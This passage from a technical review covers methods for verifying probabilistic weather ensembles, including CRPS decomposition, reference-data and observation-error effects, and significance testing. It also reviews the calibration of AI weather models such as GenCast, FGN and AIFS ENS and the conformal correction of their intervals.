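Recalibration is difficult for a continuous variable such as temperature. For rain or no rain, the evaluator can group the days with the same forecast probability and use the observed frequency in each group. But an ensemble almost never gives the same temperature distribution on two days, so each group would contain a single day. The recalibrated forecast would then be that day's outcome, S_c would be zero, and the whole score would count as miscalibration.

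### Hersbach's version

In 2000, Hersbach avoided this problem by pooling all cases for each gap between neighbouring members. With m members, the forecast probability of an outcome below gap ℓ is p = ℓ/m. The method estimates the average width g of that gap and the frequency o with which the outcome was below its middle. The reliability part, which corresponds to miscalibration, is the sum of g(p − o)² over all gaps, including terms for outcomes outside the ensemble. Uncertainty is the score of the reference, and discrimination is whatever remains.

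The result is close to a rank histogram in which wide gaps count more, and it misses some of the same faults. In the earlier inflation example, the ensemble with added noise scores 0.564, the same as climatology. For a very large ensemble, Hersbach's method gives 0 for both miscalibration and discrimination, as if the forecasts were reliable but no more informative than climatology. But proper recalibration would reduce the score to 0.178, so miscalibration and discrimination should both be 0.386.

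Discrimination can be negative. Arnold and colleagues give an example with two equally common forecasts. One puts half its probability on 1 and half on 2, and the outcome is always 3. The other splits its probability evenly between 0 and 3, and the outcome is always 0. Anyone who knew this pattern could predict every outcome exactly, but a slightly modified version of Hersbach's method gives a discrimination of −1/8.

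Leutbecher points out in his training notes that the parts, unlike the CRPS, also cannot be averaged across regions or seasons. To get the parts for two regions combined, an evaluator must recompute them from the underlying gap statistics.

### Recalibration by ranking

Arnold and colleagues replace the requirement that forecasts be identical with the weaker assumption that higher forecasts should be followed by higher outcomes. Their method has four steps.

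1. Rank the forecasts where possible. One forecast is higher than another if it gives at least as large a chance of exceeding every threshold.
2. Find the recalibrated distributions that keep this ranking and have the lowest possible mean CRPS for the observed outcomes. The technique is called isotonic distributional regression, and the solution is unique.
3. Compute the average scores of the original, recalibrated and reference forecasts.
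4. Subtract them as above.

An example with four single-valued forecasts shows how the second step works.

| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Recalibrated forecast | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 13 or 15, half each | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 13 | 13 or 15, half each | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The forecast for day 3 is higher than the one for day 2, but the outcome is lower, so the method pools the two days. The mean score falls from 1.75 to 0.25, and the reference forecast scores 1.44. Miscalibration is therefore 1.75 − 0.25 = 1.50, discrimination is 1.44 − 0.25 = 1.19, and uncertainty is 1.44.

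Four cases are far too few, and the recalibrated forecasts fit the outcomes almost perfectly because they were fitted to those same outcomes. This effect weakens in larger samples but never disappears, so even a perfectly calibrated system gets a positive miscalibration estimate. To judge how much of the estimate is real, an evaluator can draw artificial outcomes from the forecasts and repeat the calculation.

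The choice of method for decomposing the CRPS matters a great deal. Arnold and colleagues compared several methods on ECMWF's one-day rainfall forecasts for Frankfurt, for which the mean CRPS was 0.75 mm and its uncertainty component was 1.21 mm.

| How the forecasts are recalibrated | Miscalibration (mm) | Discrimination (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Hersbach's method, modified | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Each rainfall threshold separately | 0.16 | 0.62 |
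| Each quantile separately | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Ranking of whole distributions | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Identical forecasts only | 0.75 | 1.21 |

A miscalibration of 0.1 mm means little without knowing the method used to calculate it. Arnold and colleagues prefer the ranking method because it evaluates the whole distribution, and they prove that the miscalibration it gives is never smaller than that from the threshold or quantile methods.

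Two normal forecasts with different standard deviations cannot strictly be ranked, because their distribution functions always cross and neither is higher at every threshold. If few forecasts can be ranked, the method's result approaches the useless one in the last row of the table. But many crossings lie far out in the tails, so Arnold and colleagues cut the distributions off at limits that change the mean CRPS by less than a thousandth. The computation grows with the square of the number of cases, so they recommend the modified Hersbach method for very large datasets.

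### Ranking systems by CRPS

Arnold and colleagues applied their method to rainfall forecasts for Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich in 2015 and 2016. ECMWF's raw ensemble discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated. Statistical corrections improved the CRPS considerably. Correction methods that assume a fixed shape for the distribution discriminated better, while more flexible methods were better calibrated. As the lead time grew from one day to five, the CRPS got worse because discrimination fell.

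A less calibrated system can have a lower CRPS. Suppose two unbiased ensembles forecast a temperature whose climatological standard deviation is 4 degrees, and all distributions are normal.

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the mean (degrees) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Spread (degrees) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean CRPS | 1.128 | 1.085 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.013 |
| Discrimination | 1.128 | 1.185 |
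| Coverage of the 90% interval | 90% | 81% |

Ensemble B's CRPS is 4% better, and its information is better too, but outcomes will fall outside its 90% intervals almost twice as often as the expected 10%. The miscalibration part of the CRPS does not show this clearly enough, because it is only 1% of the score and responds as weakly to spread as the CRPS does. A report should therefore give coverage as well as the CRPS and its parts. It would also help to give B's score after widening, 1.072, since B would then be both calibrated and the better system.

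### Potential CRPS for single forecasts

Some leading AI weather models issue one forecast instead of an ensemble. The CRPS of a single forecast equals its absolute error, which includes a heavy penalty for expressing no uncertainty, so comparing it directly with an ensemble's CRPS is unfair. Comparing single forecasts with each other by squared error is also awkward, because AI models are often trained to minimize it and physics-based models are not.

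Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) propose the potential CRPS in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*. They apply the ranking method to the forecasts and outcomes at each place, which turns each single-number forecast into a distribution, and report the mean CRPS of those distributions. This mean is S_c, the score with miscalibration removed, and it is 0.25 in the four-day example.

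Only the order of the forecasts affects the potential CRPS. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, Gneiting and colleagues expressed the same information as a mean, a median and a 90% quantile forecast. The root-mean-square errors were 7.58, 7.75 and 12.46, but the potential CRPS was 3.52 for all three.

They then compared 2020 forecasts from two AI models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, all starting from ECMWF's operational analysis. GraphCast had the best potential CRPS for surface pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time from one to ten days. The potential CRPS of ECMWF's single forecast was close to the actual CRPS of its ensemble. It was slightly better than the ensemble's CRPS at one day and worse at seven and ten days, when an ensemble adds more information.

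The potential CRPS estimates how good a forecast could become, not whether it is calibrated now. A forecast that is always 10 degrees too warm gets the same potential CRPS as the same forecast without the bias. The potential CRPS can therefore rank forecasts differently from the raw scores, as *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) found when comparing rainfall forecasts from HRRR, a high-resolution physics-based model, and a version of GraphCast.

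The recalibration also uses the outcomes it is scored on, which no real forecaster could do, and it needs at least several hundred cases. Gneiting and colleagues designed it for single-valued forecasts of one variable at one place and lead time, so it cannot show whether a model's maps are physically consistent.

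## What should an ensemble be checked against, and over how many cases?

The tests described so far compare an ensemble with the true value, which nobody knows exactly. Evaluators must use an estimate, and only for a limited number of dates and places. The choice of estimate and cases can change which ensemble looks calibrated and which of two systems looks better.

### Four kinds of reference

Two of the usual references, the analysis and ERA5, come from data assimilation. The analysis is the estimate of the atmosphere from which a forecast system starts. ECMWF produced ERA5 with a 2016 version of its model. The alternatives are satellite products and weather station observations.

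| Reference | Main weakness | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| A system's own starting analysis | Shares errors with the system's forecasts | The system that starts from it, mostly in the first days |
| ERA5 | Poor for rainfall, weaker near the surface | AI models that learned from it |
| Satellite products | Infer rainfall and other quantities indirectly | Models that learned from the same product |
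| Weather stations | Uneven coverage, and each measures one point | Models with fine grids, and forecasts corrected with station data |

In *WeatherBench 2*, a benchmark for global weather models, Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) consider ERA5 a good reference for pressure patterns and for wind and temperature above the surface. They trust it least for rainfall, because it does not use rain-radar data directly and often differs greatly from rain gauges. Price and colleagues left rainfall out of GenCast's main results because they lacked confidence in ERA5's rainfall values. ERA5's near-surface temperature can also be wrong, as *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) reports. A model that reproduces such an error scores better against ERA5 than one that avoids it.

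### Why GenCast and ECMWF's ensemble had different references

GenCast was trained on ERA5 and started its test forecasts from it, whereas ECMWF's ensemble starts from the centre's operational analysis. Price and colleagues therefore scored GenCast against ERA5 and ECMWF's ensemble against the operational analysis. Scoring both against ERA5 would have given ECMWF's ensemble an error at the start of the forecast, because ERA5 and the operational analysis differ. WeatherBench 2 uses separate references for the same reason. The effect is largest in the first days, but it lasts longer for near-surface temperature, probably because of a bias between the two analyses.

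When two ensembles are scored against different references, part of the difference in their scores could come from the references. Alet and colleagues checked this using 2023 forecasts from a version of GenCast given extra training on ECMWF's operational starting states. They scored it and ECMWF's ensemble against those states, and GenCast kept its earlier advantage. For models that exist only in an ERA5 version, Gneiting and colleagues suggest computing the score twice, once against each analysis, which shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of analysis.

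ERA5 also contains information that a real forecast could not have. It combines observations over 12-hour windows, so its state for midnight UTC uses measurements from up to nine hours later. ECMWF's operational analysis uses observations from only about three hours ahead. According to Rasp and colleagues, the longer window can change GraphCast's error by up to 5%. Price and colleagues therefore started GenCast at 06 and 18 UTC, when ERA5 also uses observations from only three hours ahead. ECMWF's ensemble used observations from three to five hours ahead, which left it with a small advantage.

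Using any single analysis as the truth favours too little spread at short lead times, as Price and colleagues point out. Suppose the analysis is typically wrong by 0.5 degrees, and an ensemble correctly starts with a spread of 0.5 degrees around it. Measured against that same analysis, the ensemble mean has no error at the start, so the ensemble appears to have far too much spread. Its CRPS is 0.234 × 0.5 = 0.12 degrees, while an ensemble with no spread gets 0, the best possible score.

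### Errors in the observations

Weather stations avoid this circularity but have their own errors. Suppose a perfect ensemble has a spread of 1 degree and the instruments have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The squared error of the ensemble mean, measured against the instruments, averages 1 + 1 = 2, so the spread-skill ratio is 1/√2 = 0.71. The 90% interval contains only 76% of the observations, and the rank histogram is U-shaped, with 18% of cases in each outer tenth. All three tests wrongly indicate that the ensemble has too little spread. The effect fades with lead time because the spread grows and the instrument error does not. With a spread of 3 degrees, the ratio would be 0.95.

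One correction subtracts the variance of the observation error from the squared error. In the example, this gives 2 − 1 = 1, and the ratio returns to 1. Dirkson and Buehner note that the correction assumes unbiased observations whose errors are independent of both the forecasts and the truth. The evaluator also needs a good estimate of the size of those errors. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1 gives a corrected ratio of 0.86, which makes a perfect ensemble look too narrow, while assuming 1.2 gives 1.34 and makes it look too wide.

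The other correction adds to each member a random error drawn from the same distribution as the instrument errors. The members then represent observations instead of true values, so the evaluator can also draw rank histograms and compute coverage or the CRPS. Both corrections are unreliable when the reference is an analysis, because its errors are related to those of the forecast used to produce it.

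### A grid cell and a point

For a station, the larger part of the error usually comes from a mismatch in scale, because a forecast value describes an area many kilometres wide while a thermometer measures one spot. Zied Ben Bouallègue estimated this mismatch in a 2020 ECMWF memo, *Accounting for representativeness in the verification of ensemble forecasts*, using a dense network of European stations. He averaged the readings in squares 20 to 150 km wide that contained at least five stations, and measured how far single stations differed from the average.

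For an 18 km grid, the spacing of ECMWF's ensemble at the time, the standard deviation for temperature is about

0.4 + 0.3 × (height difference in metres)^¼

where the height difference is between the station and the model's terrain. This gives 0.4 degrees when the heights match and about 1.35 degrees when they differ by 100 metres. The correction also shifts the forecast by 0.65 degrees per 100 metres.

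Adding this noise to the members of ECMWF's ensemble for the summer of 2018 improved the one-day CRPS by about 11% for temperature and 15% for wind speed. The forecasts themselves were unchanged, so the improvement came entirely from allowing for what a station measures. Without the noise, the wind forecasts had about the same CRPS one day ahead as 15 days ahead, which is implausible. With it, the score got steadily worse until about day 7. The noise model underestimates the mismatch for wind in autumn and winter and overestimates it in summer.

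The mismatch can also make an ensemble look better calibrated than it is. A coarse ensemble that matches the variability at single points without any added noise probably has too much spread for the area averages it is supposed to forecast. A developer who trusted the station result would leave the excess spread in place.

An ensemble compared directly with station observations can score badly even when its forecasts contain useful information. Kocsis and Baran compared wind forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based and AI ensembles with observations from 9,246 stations, using the nearest grid point and no added noise. Both ensembles had a worse CRPS than climatology. After statistical correction with recent station data, both beat climatology for up to 11 days.

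### Scores that reward the wrong forecast

Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, shows that observation error also affects proper scores, which then favour good forecasts of the observations rather than of the truth. A proper score can therefore rank a worse forecast of the truth above a better one. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the truth and the instrument errors both have a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster issues the true distribution and the other issues a wider one that matches the observations.

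| | Spread of 1 (correct) | Spread of 1.41 (too wide) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected CRPS against the truth | 0.564 | 0.584 |
| Against the observations | 0.818 | 0.798 |
| Against the observations, with noise added to the members | 0.798 | 0.807 |

The worse forecaster gets the better score when both are checked against the observations. Adding noise to the ensemble members corrects the ranking, but the score still depends on the quality of the instruments. If a weather service installed better thermometers, its forecasts would appear to improve even if the forecasts themselves had not changed, and worse observations could hide a real improvement. Ferro proposes error-corrected scores, which on average equal the score the forecasts would have received against the truth.

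Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, derive another correction with the same average. It averages the ordinary score over the possible true values, weighted by their probability given the observation. Suppose the true values and the forecast are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the instrument error also has standard deviation 1, and the instrument reads 2. Half of that departure is expected to be instrument error, so the true value given the reading is normal with mean 1 and variance 0.5. The corrected CRPS is 0.72 instead of 1.45.

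Naveau and Bessac prove that their scores never vary more from case to case than Ferro's, so the average converges over fewer cases. When the instrument error is as large as the natural variability, their logarithmic score for a perfect forecast has one sixteenth the variance of Ferro's version. However, their method requires the evaluator to know the distribution of true values as well as the size of the error. Evaluators seldom use either method. Bessac and Naveau (2021) note in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* that few studies of forecast evaluation have addressed errors in the reference data.

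### How many cases are there really?

If n cases are independent, a coverage estimate near 90% has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

If a model's 90% intervals are calibrated and the cases are independent, the standard error of the measured coverage is 3 percentage points for 100 cases and about 1 point for 1,000. A measured coverage of 86% is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence with 100 cases and strong evidence with 1,000.

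A global test has far fewer independent cases than comparisons. A grid with 0.25° spacing has about a million points, so two forecasts a day for a year give more than 700 million comparisons at each lead time. Counting each one as an independent case in the formula would give a standard error of about a thousandth of a percentage point. That is far too small, because one high-pressure system can cover thousands of grid points for several days, and if the ensemble misses it, the forecasts at all of those points are wrong together.

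If the misses at different places have an average correlation of 0.02 on any one date, the standard error for that date can never be smaller than it would be with 50 independent places, however fine the grid. Similarly, if the misses at one station have a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, halving with each further day, then n days are worth about n/3 independent ones. A year of daily forecasts then amounts to about 122 independent cases, which raises the standard error from 1.6 points to 2.7.

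The block bootstrap estimates uncertainty without requiring the evaluator to model these correlations.

1. Average each system's score over all places, which leaves one number per system for each date.
2. Draw runs of consecutive dates at random, with repeats allowed, until they make up a record as long as the original. Use the same dates for both systems.
3. Compute the difference between the systems for this artificial record.
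4. Repeat a thousand times or more and see how much the difference varies.

Averaging over places first preserves the dependence between them, and resampling runs of consecutive dates preserves most of the dependence between days. Kocsis and Baran used 2,000 resampled records with runs of random length, and the ECMWF memo used 1,000 with three-day runs. The runs need to be longer than the dependence between days lasts, so three days may be too short for forecasts a week or more ahead. But long runs require a long record, and Kocsis and Baran's 79-day test period contains only about eight separate ten-day runs.

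A bootstrap cannot represent seasons or places missing from the sample. Kocsis and Baran found that, from mid-September to the end of November 2025, the raw physics-based ensemble had a CRPS about 4% better than the AI ensemble's at every lead time. In an earlier scorecard by Lang and colleagues, covering February to September 2024, the AI ensemble scored significantly better for the same variable in the tropics and the northern hemisphere. Kocsis and Baran suggest that the different periods and sets of stations may explain the difference. The problem is harder in climate evaluation because the observed record covers only a few decades.

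### Testing hundreds of results at once

Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ECMWF's ensemble on 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time, and counted a difference as significant if p was below 0.05. If the two systems had been equally good, about 66 combinations would still have shown a significant difference by chance. GenCast was significantly better on 1,286, so chance cannot explain its lead.

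A scorecard with 5% or 10% of its cells marked as significant is much harder to interpret. The cells are not independent, because a system that forecasts temperature well at one height on day 5 usually does so at the next height and on day 6. False positives therefore cluster and can look like a real pattern. The simplest protection is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/1,320, or about 0.00004. That is stricter than necessary when the results are related, and it can hide real differences. Another option is to choose a few main comparisons before looking at the scores.

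### Years the model has not seen

An AI model can fit the particular weather of its training years, so developers test it on later ones. Price and colleagues trained GenCast on data from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. A developer who tries many designs and keeps the one that scores best on a given year also fits that year, even if the model never trained on it. Alet and colleagues used 2022 to choose FGN's design. They then fixed the design, retrained the model on data up to the end of 2022, and reported results for 2023.

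A single test year can also mislead if its weather was unusual. Rasp and colleagues found that all the models they compared for 2020 tended to be too cold over Siberia, which had a persistent heat wave that year that none of the models fully predicted. The cold bias may therefore be due more to that year's weather than to a general fault in the models. Rasp and colleagues found similar relative scores for 2018 and 2020, so one year seems enough for most average scores, but they warn that extreme events need larger samples.

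### Averages over the whole globe

As with the spread-skill ratio, opposite errors in coverage can cancel when an evaluator pools regions. The belt between 30°S and 30°N covers half the Earth's surface. If an ensemble's 90% intervals contain the observed value 83% of the time there and 97% of the time elsewhere, global coverage is exactly the intended 90%. Rasp and colleagues warn against reading too much into global spread-skill ratios, because the tropics and the higher latitudes behave differently.

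Dirkson and Buehner stress that evaluators must remove the bias at each location before averaging over space. Otherwise, the leftover error looks like a lack of ensemble spread. For example, if one place has a constant bias of +1 and another has −1, their average bias is zero, yet each bias adds 1 to the squared error at its location.

### What WeatherBench 2 fixes

Many of these choices are conventions, and comparisons between papers are reliable only if the conventions match. WeatherBench 2 provides reference data, baseline forecasts and open-source code, and sets the following rules:

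- **Dates:** all forecasts that start at 00 and 12 UTC in 2020.
- **Grid:** a common spacing of 1.5°, about 170 km at the equator, with each grid cell weighted by its area.
- **Main results:** eight variables, including near-surface temperature, wind speed and rainfall.
- **Scores:** the fair CRPS and the spread-skill ratio for ensembles.
- **Climatology:** the 30 years from 1990 to 2019, each treated as one ensemble member.

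The benchmark lets developers choose the training data, model resolution and starting states, so it compares whole forecast systems rather than model designs. Its starting times also let models that start from ERA5 benefit from the nine-hour look-ahead. Rasp and colleagues include a baseline with the same benefit, a set of forecasts that ECMWF ran from ERA5 with the model version used to produce it. They also encourage developers to start their models from operational analyses, as Alet and colleagues later did.

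The GenCast and FGN papers report the standard CRPS, so their published scores are not directly comparable with the benchmark's. The benchmark does not correct its spread-skill ratio for ensemble size, so small ensembles appear to have too little spread. The coarse grid avoids penalizing coarse models, but it removes the local detail that finer models add. An ensemble calibrated for averages over 170 km may still be overconfident about a single town.

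## How well calibrated are current AI weather ensembles?

Developers of the leading AI ensembles report better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and, in most cases, spread-skill ratios close to 1. But in June 2026, Asch and colleagues found that the prediction intervals of three such models mostly contained the true value less often than they should. Both results can hold because the CRPS responds weakly to errors in spread, global ratios can hide regional faults, and even a perfect ensemble would show part of the measured shortfall in coverage.

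### Two ways to train an ensemble

GenCast is a diffusion model trained to remove random noise added to real weather states, given the two preceding states. Each forecast step starts from pure noise and applies the network several times to remove it, and a different noise sample gives a different ensemble member. Training does not measure the ensemble's spread, so calibration depends on how accurately the network has learned the distribution of the next state.

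Developers train FGN and AIFS-CRPS on the CRPS. They run the network two or more times from the same starting state with different random numbers, compute a fair or almost fair CRPS for the resulting members, and adjust the network to lower it. The score directly rewards distance between members. Each forecast step takes a single pass, so FGN needs just under a minute for a 15-day forecast, compared with about eight minutes for GenCast. The lighter computation also lets developers train over sequences of steps, up to 48 hours for FGN and 72 hours for AIFS-CRPS, so training penalizes errors in spread that build up between steps. GenCast's training covers only one 12-hour step.

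### Results on the CRPS

The main comparisons come from the developers of each model. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results for GenCast, and Alet and colleagues give those for FGN. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) describes the model that ECMWF has run daily since July 2025. *U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) describes a CRPS-trained model that needs less computing power, has a coarse 1.5° grid and is built from a standard image-processing network. In the table, a target is one combination of variable, height and lead time.

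| Model | Compared with | Test period | Targets with better CRPS | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 2019 | 97.2% of 1,320 | 10% to 30% where largest |
| FGN | GenCast, operational version | 2023 | 99.9% | 6.5% on average, up to 18% |
| AIFS ENS, version 1 | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | March 2024 to February 2025 | Most variables above the surface | Up to 25% |
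| U-Cast, four networks | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 2020 | 92.9% | 5.0% on average, up to 23.7% |
| U-Cast, four networks | GenCast | 2020 | Roughly even | 0.2% on average |

GenCast's figure is slightly below the 97.4% in the preprint by Price and colleagues. GenCast made its largest gains in the first three to five days, for surface variables and for temperature and humidity in the lower atmosphere.

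The rows do not form a single ranking, because the years, grids and versions differ. U-Cast's lead over the physics-based ensemble may also be overstated. Its forecasts start from ERA5 at 00 and 12 UTC, and ERA5 at those times includes observations from up to nine hours later. This look-ahead can change an AI model's error by up to 5%, as much as U-Cast's average gain. The grid difference, however, favors GenCast, which computes its forecasts at 0.25° before the benchmark averages them to 1.5°. U-Cast trailed GenCast mainly on near-surface temperature and at 12 hours, where fine detail helps most.

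Most of FGN's gain over GenCast comes from smaller errors rather than better calibration. The error of its ensemble mean was 5.8% lower on average. If the spread shrinks in proportion to the error, CRPS falls by the same percentage, which would account for most of the 6.5% improvement. FGN's larger size and four networks do not fully explain the gain. Alet and colleagues trained a smaller version with one network and no multi-step training, and it still beat GenCast on almost all targets.

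An ensemble can also score well while being badly calibrated. To test how much diffusion contributed, Price and colleagues built a second model with GenCast's architecture that makes a single forecast. They then created an ensemble by adding random noise to the model's starting states. This ensemble matched or beat ECMWF's on 82% of targets, but its spread-skill ratios were substantially below 1 and its rank histograms were U-shaped.

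### Too much spread or too little

GenCast has spread-skill ratios very slightly below 1 and mostly flat rank histograms, about as good as those of ECMWF's ensemble. However, Price and colleagues start the published model from the ERA5 analysis, without the perturbations used in the preprint, and also score it against ERA5, so this test cannot detect that the members leave out uncertainty about the starting state. The operational version, which DeepMind trained further on ECMWF's analyses, is slightly less well calibrated than the published one. In the 2023 comparison, its ratios were a little worse than FGN's for the first five to seven days, while FGN's stayed close to 1 at all lead times.

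AIFS ENS has the opposite fault for many variables above the surface, where its spread is larger than the error of its mean. In the earlier evaluation by Lang and colleagues, the excess was clearest for 500 hPa height outside the tropics. AIFS ENS had a better CRPS than the physics-based ensemble in that evaluation, but its spread matched its error less well. The likely cause is that AIFS ENS takes its starting states from the physics-based ensemble, and ECMWF adds fast-growing perturbations to those states to give the physics-based ensemble enough spread. The AI model makes smaller errors and probably does not need these perturbations.

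Training may add to the problem because every member starts from the same unperturbed analysis, so the network can learn to represent uncertainty about the starting state with its own random noise. Perturbing the starting states as well would then count part of that uncertainty twice. Lang and colleagues found better reliability in first tests with a different perturbation size. They also tested the coarser version on 46-day forecasts from 260 start dates, and spread matched error closely at all lead times for the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a large pattern of wind and rain that moves east through the tropics over one to two months.

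U-Cast has slightly too little spread. It creates members using dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the network's internal signals on each run. Rühling Cachay and colleagues report spread-to-error ratios above 0.85 for nearly all variables and lead times when they combine four networks. For a normal distribution and a large ensemble, a ratio of 0.85 means that the 90% interval covers only 84% of outcomes, but the CRPS is just 0.6% worse. They also tried the kind of random input that FGN uses, which gave better spread but a clearly worse CRPS from one to seven days ahead, and they kept dropout. A developer who selects designs by CRPS can therefore choose the less calibrated one.

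The most direct comparison of the two training methods comes from HRRRCast, the AI model for detailed forecasts over the United States. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (October 2026) compares ten-member ensembles from its main version, a diffusion model, and from a version trained on the CRPS with a design like FGN's. The CRPS-trained model had ratios much closer to 1 for most variables and lead times, while the diffusion ensemble was consistently too narrow. Both had too little spread for rainfall and radar reflectivity, which matter most for storms. The developers still prefer diffusion because it produces sharper and more coherent storms. GenCast's results show that diffusion does not always produce too little spread, so the finding may not carry over to global models.

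The diffusion version of HRRRCast also shows that a narrow ensemble can score better on the CRPS. From late July to early October 2026, its developers compared its forecasts of three-hour rainfall with those of HREF, a US ensemble that combines several physics-based models. HRRRCast's spread was far smaller than its error, and HREF's was larger than its error. HRRRCast still had the better CRPS, partly because its error was about 9% lower. For rain above 0.6 mm, HREF's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, while HRRRCast's were too high when it forecast a 50% or 75% chance. For rain above 25 mm, HRRRCast's probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies than HREF's. When each system was most confident of such heavy rain, it occurred 39% of the time for HRRRCast and 16% for HREF.

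### A coverage test of three models

Asch and colleagues tested coverage at every grid point for GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM. They used forecasts of near-surface temperature and 12-hour rainfall from 2022 to 2024, mainly five days ahead. They treated ERA5 as the truth, except for NeuralGCM's rainfall, which they compared with a satellite product used to train the model.

At most target levels, the intervals contained the truth too rarely. GenCast's temperature intervals were poor over the Andes and India, AIFS-ENS's were poor over central Africa, and NeuralGCM's rainfall intervals were poor over the Sahara. GenCast covered near-surface temperature better over the ocean than over land, while NeuralGCM covered it better over land. Coverage was even lower on days when the truth was extreme, but this would happen to a perfect ensemble too, as the section on extreme weather explains.

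Asch and colleagues compared these results with the nominal levels, but they found the interval's ends by interpolating between members. With this method, even a perfect ensemble of M members has a coverage of only (M − 1)/(M + 1) times the nominal level, by the formula given earlier.

| Model | Members | 50% interval | 80% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS-ENS | 25 | 46.2% | 73.8% | 83.1% |
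| NeuralGCM | 51 | 48.1% | 76.9% | 86.5% |
| GenCast | 56 (52 in 2024) | 48.2% | 77.2% | 86.8% |

At the 90% level, a shortfall of about 3 points for GenCast and NeuralGCM, or 7 points for AIFS-ENS, is therefore not evidence of miscalibration. The allowance for AIFS-ENS is large only because Asch and colleagues generated 25 members. With the 51 members that ECMWF runs, a perfectly calibrated ensemble would reach 86.5% coverage.

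Ensemble size cannot explain the regional differences, because it lowers coverage by the same amount everywhere. Chance cannot explain the large differences either. Each grid point has about 1,100 forecasts from GenCast, 365 from NeuralGCM and just over 300 from AIFS-ENS, so the standard error of coverage would be between 1 and 2 percentage points if the forecasts were independent. Dependence between nearby dates makes the standard error larger, but not large enough to produce coherent regions of very poor coverage.

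Using ERA5 as the reference may explain some of the regional pattern for GenCast and AIFS-ENS. Asch and colleagues used the operational version of GenCast, and the developers of both models had trained them further on ECMWF's operational analyses, which differ from ERA5, especially near the surface. If a forecast has a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the two analyses differ by a constant 1 degree, the 90% interval of a perfect forecast of one analysis would cover the other only 86% of the time, even with unlimited members. Scoring the same forecasts against both analyses would show how much this matters in the Andes or India. NeuralGCM's temperature forecasts avoid the problem because its developers trained it on ERA5.

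The test may make AIFS-ENS look better than it is, because ECMWF's additional training used analyses up to 2023, which included two of the three test years.

Rainfall complicates the test in a different way, because it cannot fall below zero. If the chance of a dry period is more than 5%, the lower end of a perfect 90% interval is zero, and no outcome can fall below it. The interval then covers at least 95% of outcomes in a very large ensemble, and about 93% with 51 members. Measured coverage of exactly 90% would suggest too little spread. In very dry places such as Antarctica, the whole interval and the true value are often zero, so coverage is close to 100% without any fault in the forecast.

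AIFS ENS can also fail the test because of errors too small for users to notice. Lang and Magnusson report that it produces traces of rain in deserts, typically below 0.1 mm in six hours. If its forecast interval runs from 0.01 to 0.08 mm and no rain falls, the observation lies outside the interval and counts as a miss.

### Correcting intervals as outcomes arrive

Asch and colleagues then corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, a family of methods that adjusts intervals using past misses and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. In its simplest form, the corrected interval on day t runs from the ensemble's lower quantile minus a padding c(t) to its upper quantile plus the same padding. A negative padding narrows the interval. For a forecast τ days ahead, the outcome arrives τ days later, and the padding changes by

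c(t + τ) = c(t + τ − 1) + η × (err(t) − α)

Here err(t) is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, α is the intended miss rate, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1 degrees, a miss adds 0.09 degrees to each side and a hit removes 0.01. One miss balances nine hits, so the padding stays level only when the interval misses 10% of the time.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T forecasts, every intermediate padding cancels, which leaves

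average miss rate = α + (c(T + τ) − c(τ)) / (ηT)

If the padding has grown from 0 to 2 degrees after 1,000 forecasts, the miss rate has been 10% + 2/(0.1 × 1,000) = 12%. If the padding is still 2 degrees after 10,000 forecasts, the miss rate has been 10.2%. The padding cannot grow forever, because it shrinks once the interval includes every possible temperature and misses stop. The term added to 10% therefore tends to zero as the number of forecasts grows.

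Asch and colleagues apply the rule to a percentile instead of degrees so that one step size suits every climate. They record how much padding each forecast of the past year would have needed and use a percentile of those amounts as the current padding. The rule moves that percentile by 0.9 points after a miss and 0.1 points after a hit. The 2021 forecasts supplied the first year of records.

The correction worked at all target levels and for lead times from one to 15 days. Coverage came within 1 percentage point of the target within days and within 0.1 percentage points in about a month. These figures must be averages over many places, because a month of forecasts at one place is too few to measure coverage that precisely. The padding responds to every miss, whatever its cause, so it also corrects for the shortfall due to ensemble size and for any mismatch between analyses.

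### What the correction leaves in place

The coverage guarantee holds for any forecast, even a useless one. For example, an interval that includes every possible temperature on nine days out of ten and no temperatures on the tenth has 90% coverage. Information about the weather must come from the original model, and a poor model gets wide intervals.

The padding also gives the right coverage only on average over time. It adds the same number of degrees to every interval in a given period, which distorts forecasts whose uncertainty changes from day to day. In the earlier example, the true standard deviation is 0.25 on settled days and 1 on unsettled ones. If a large ensemble has half the correct spread on both, its 90% intervals cover only 59% of outcomes on either kind of day. Padding each end of the intervals by about 0.48 degrees raises average coverage to 90%, but coverage is then 99%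 on settled days and 81% on unsettled ones.

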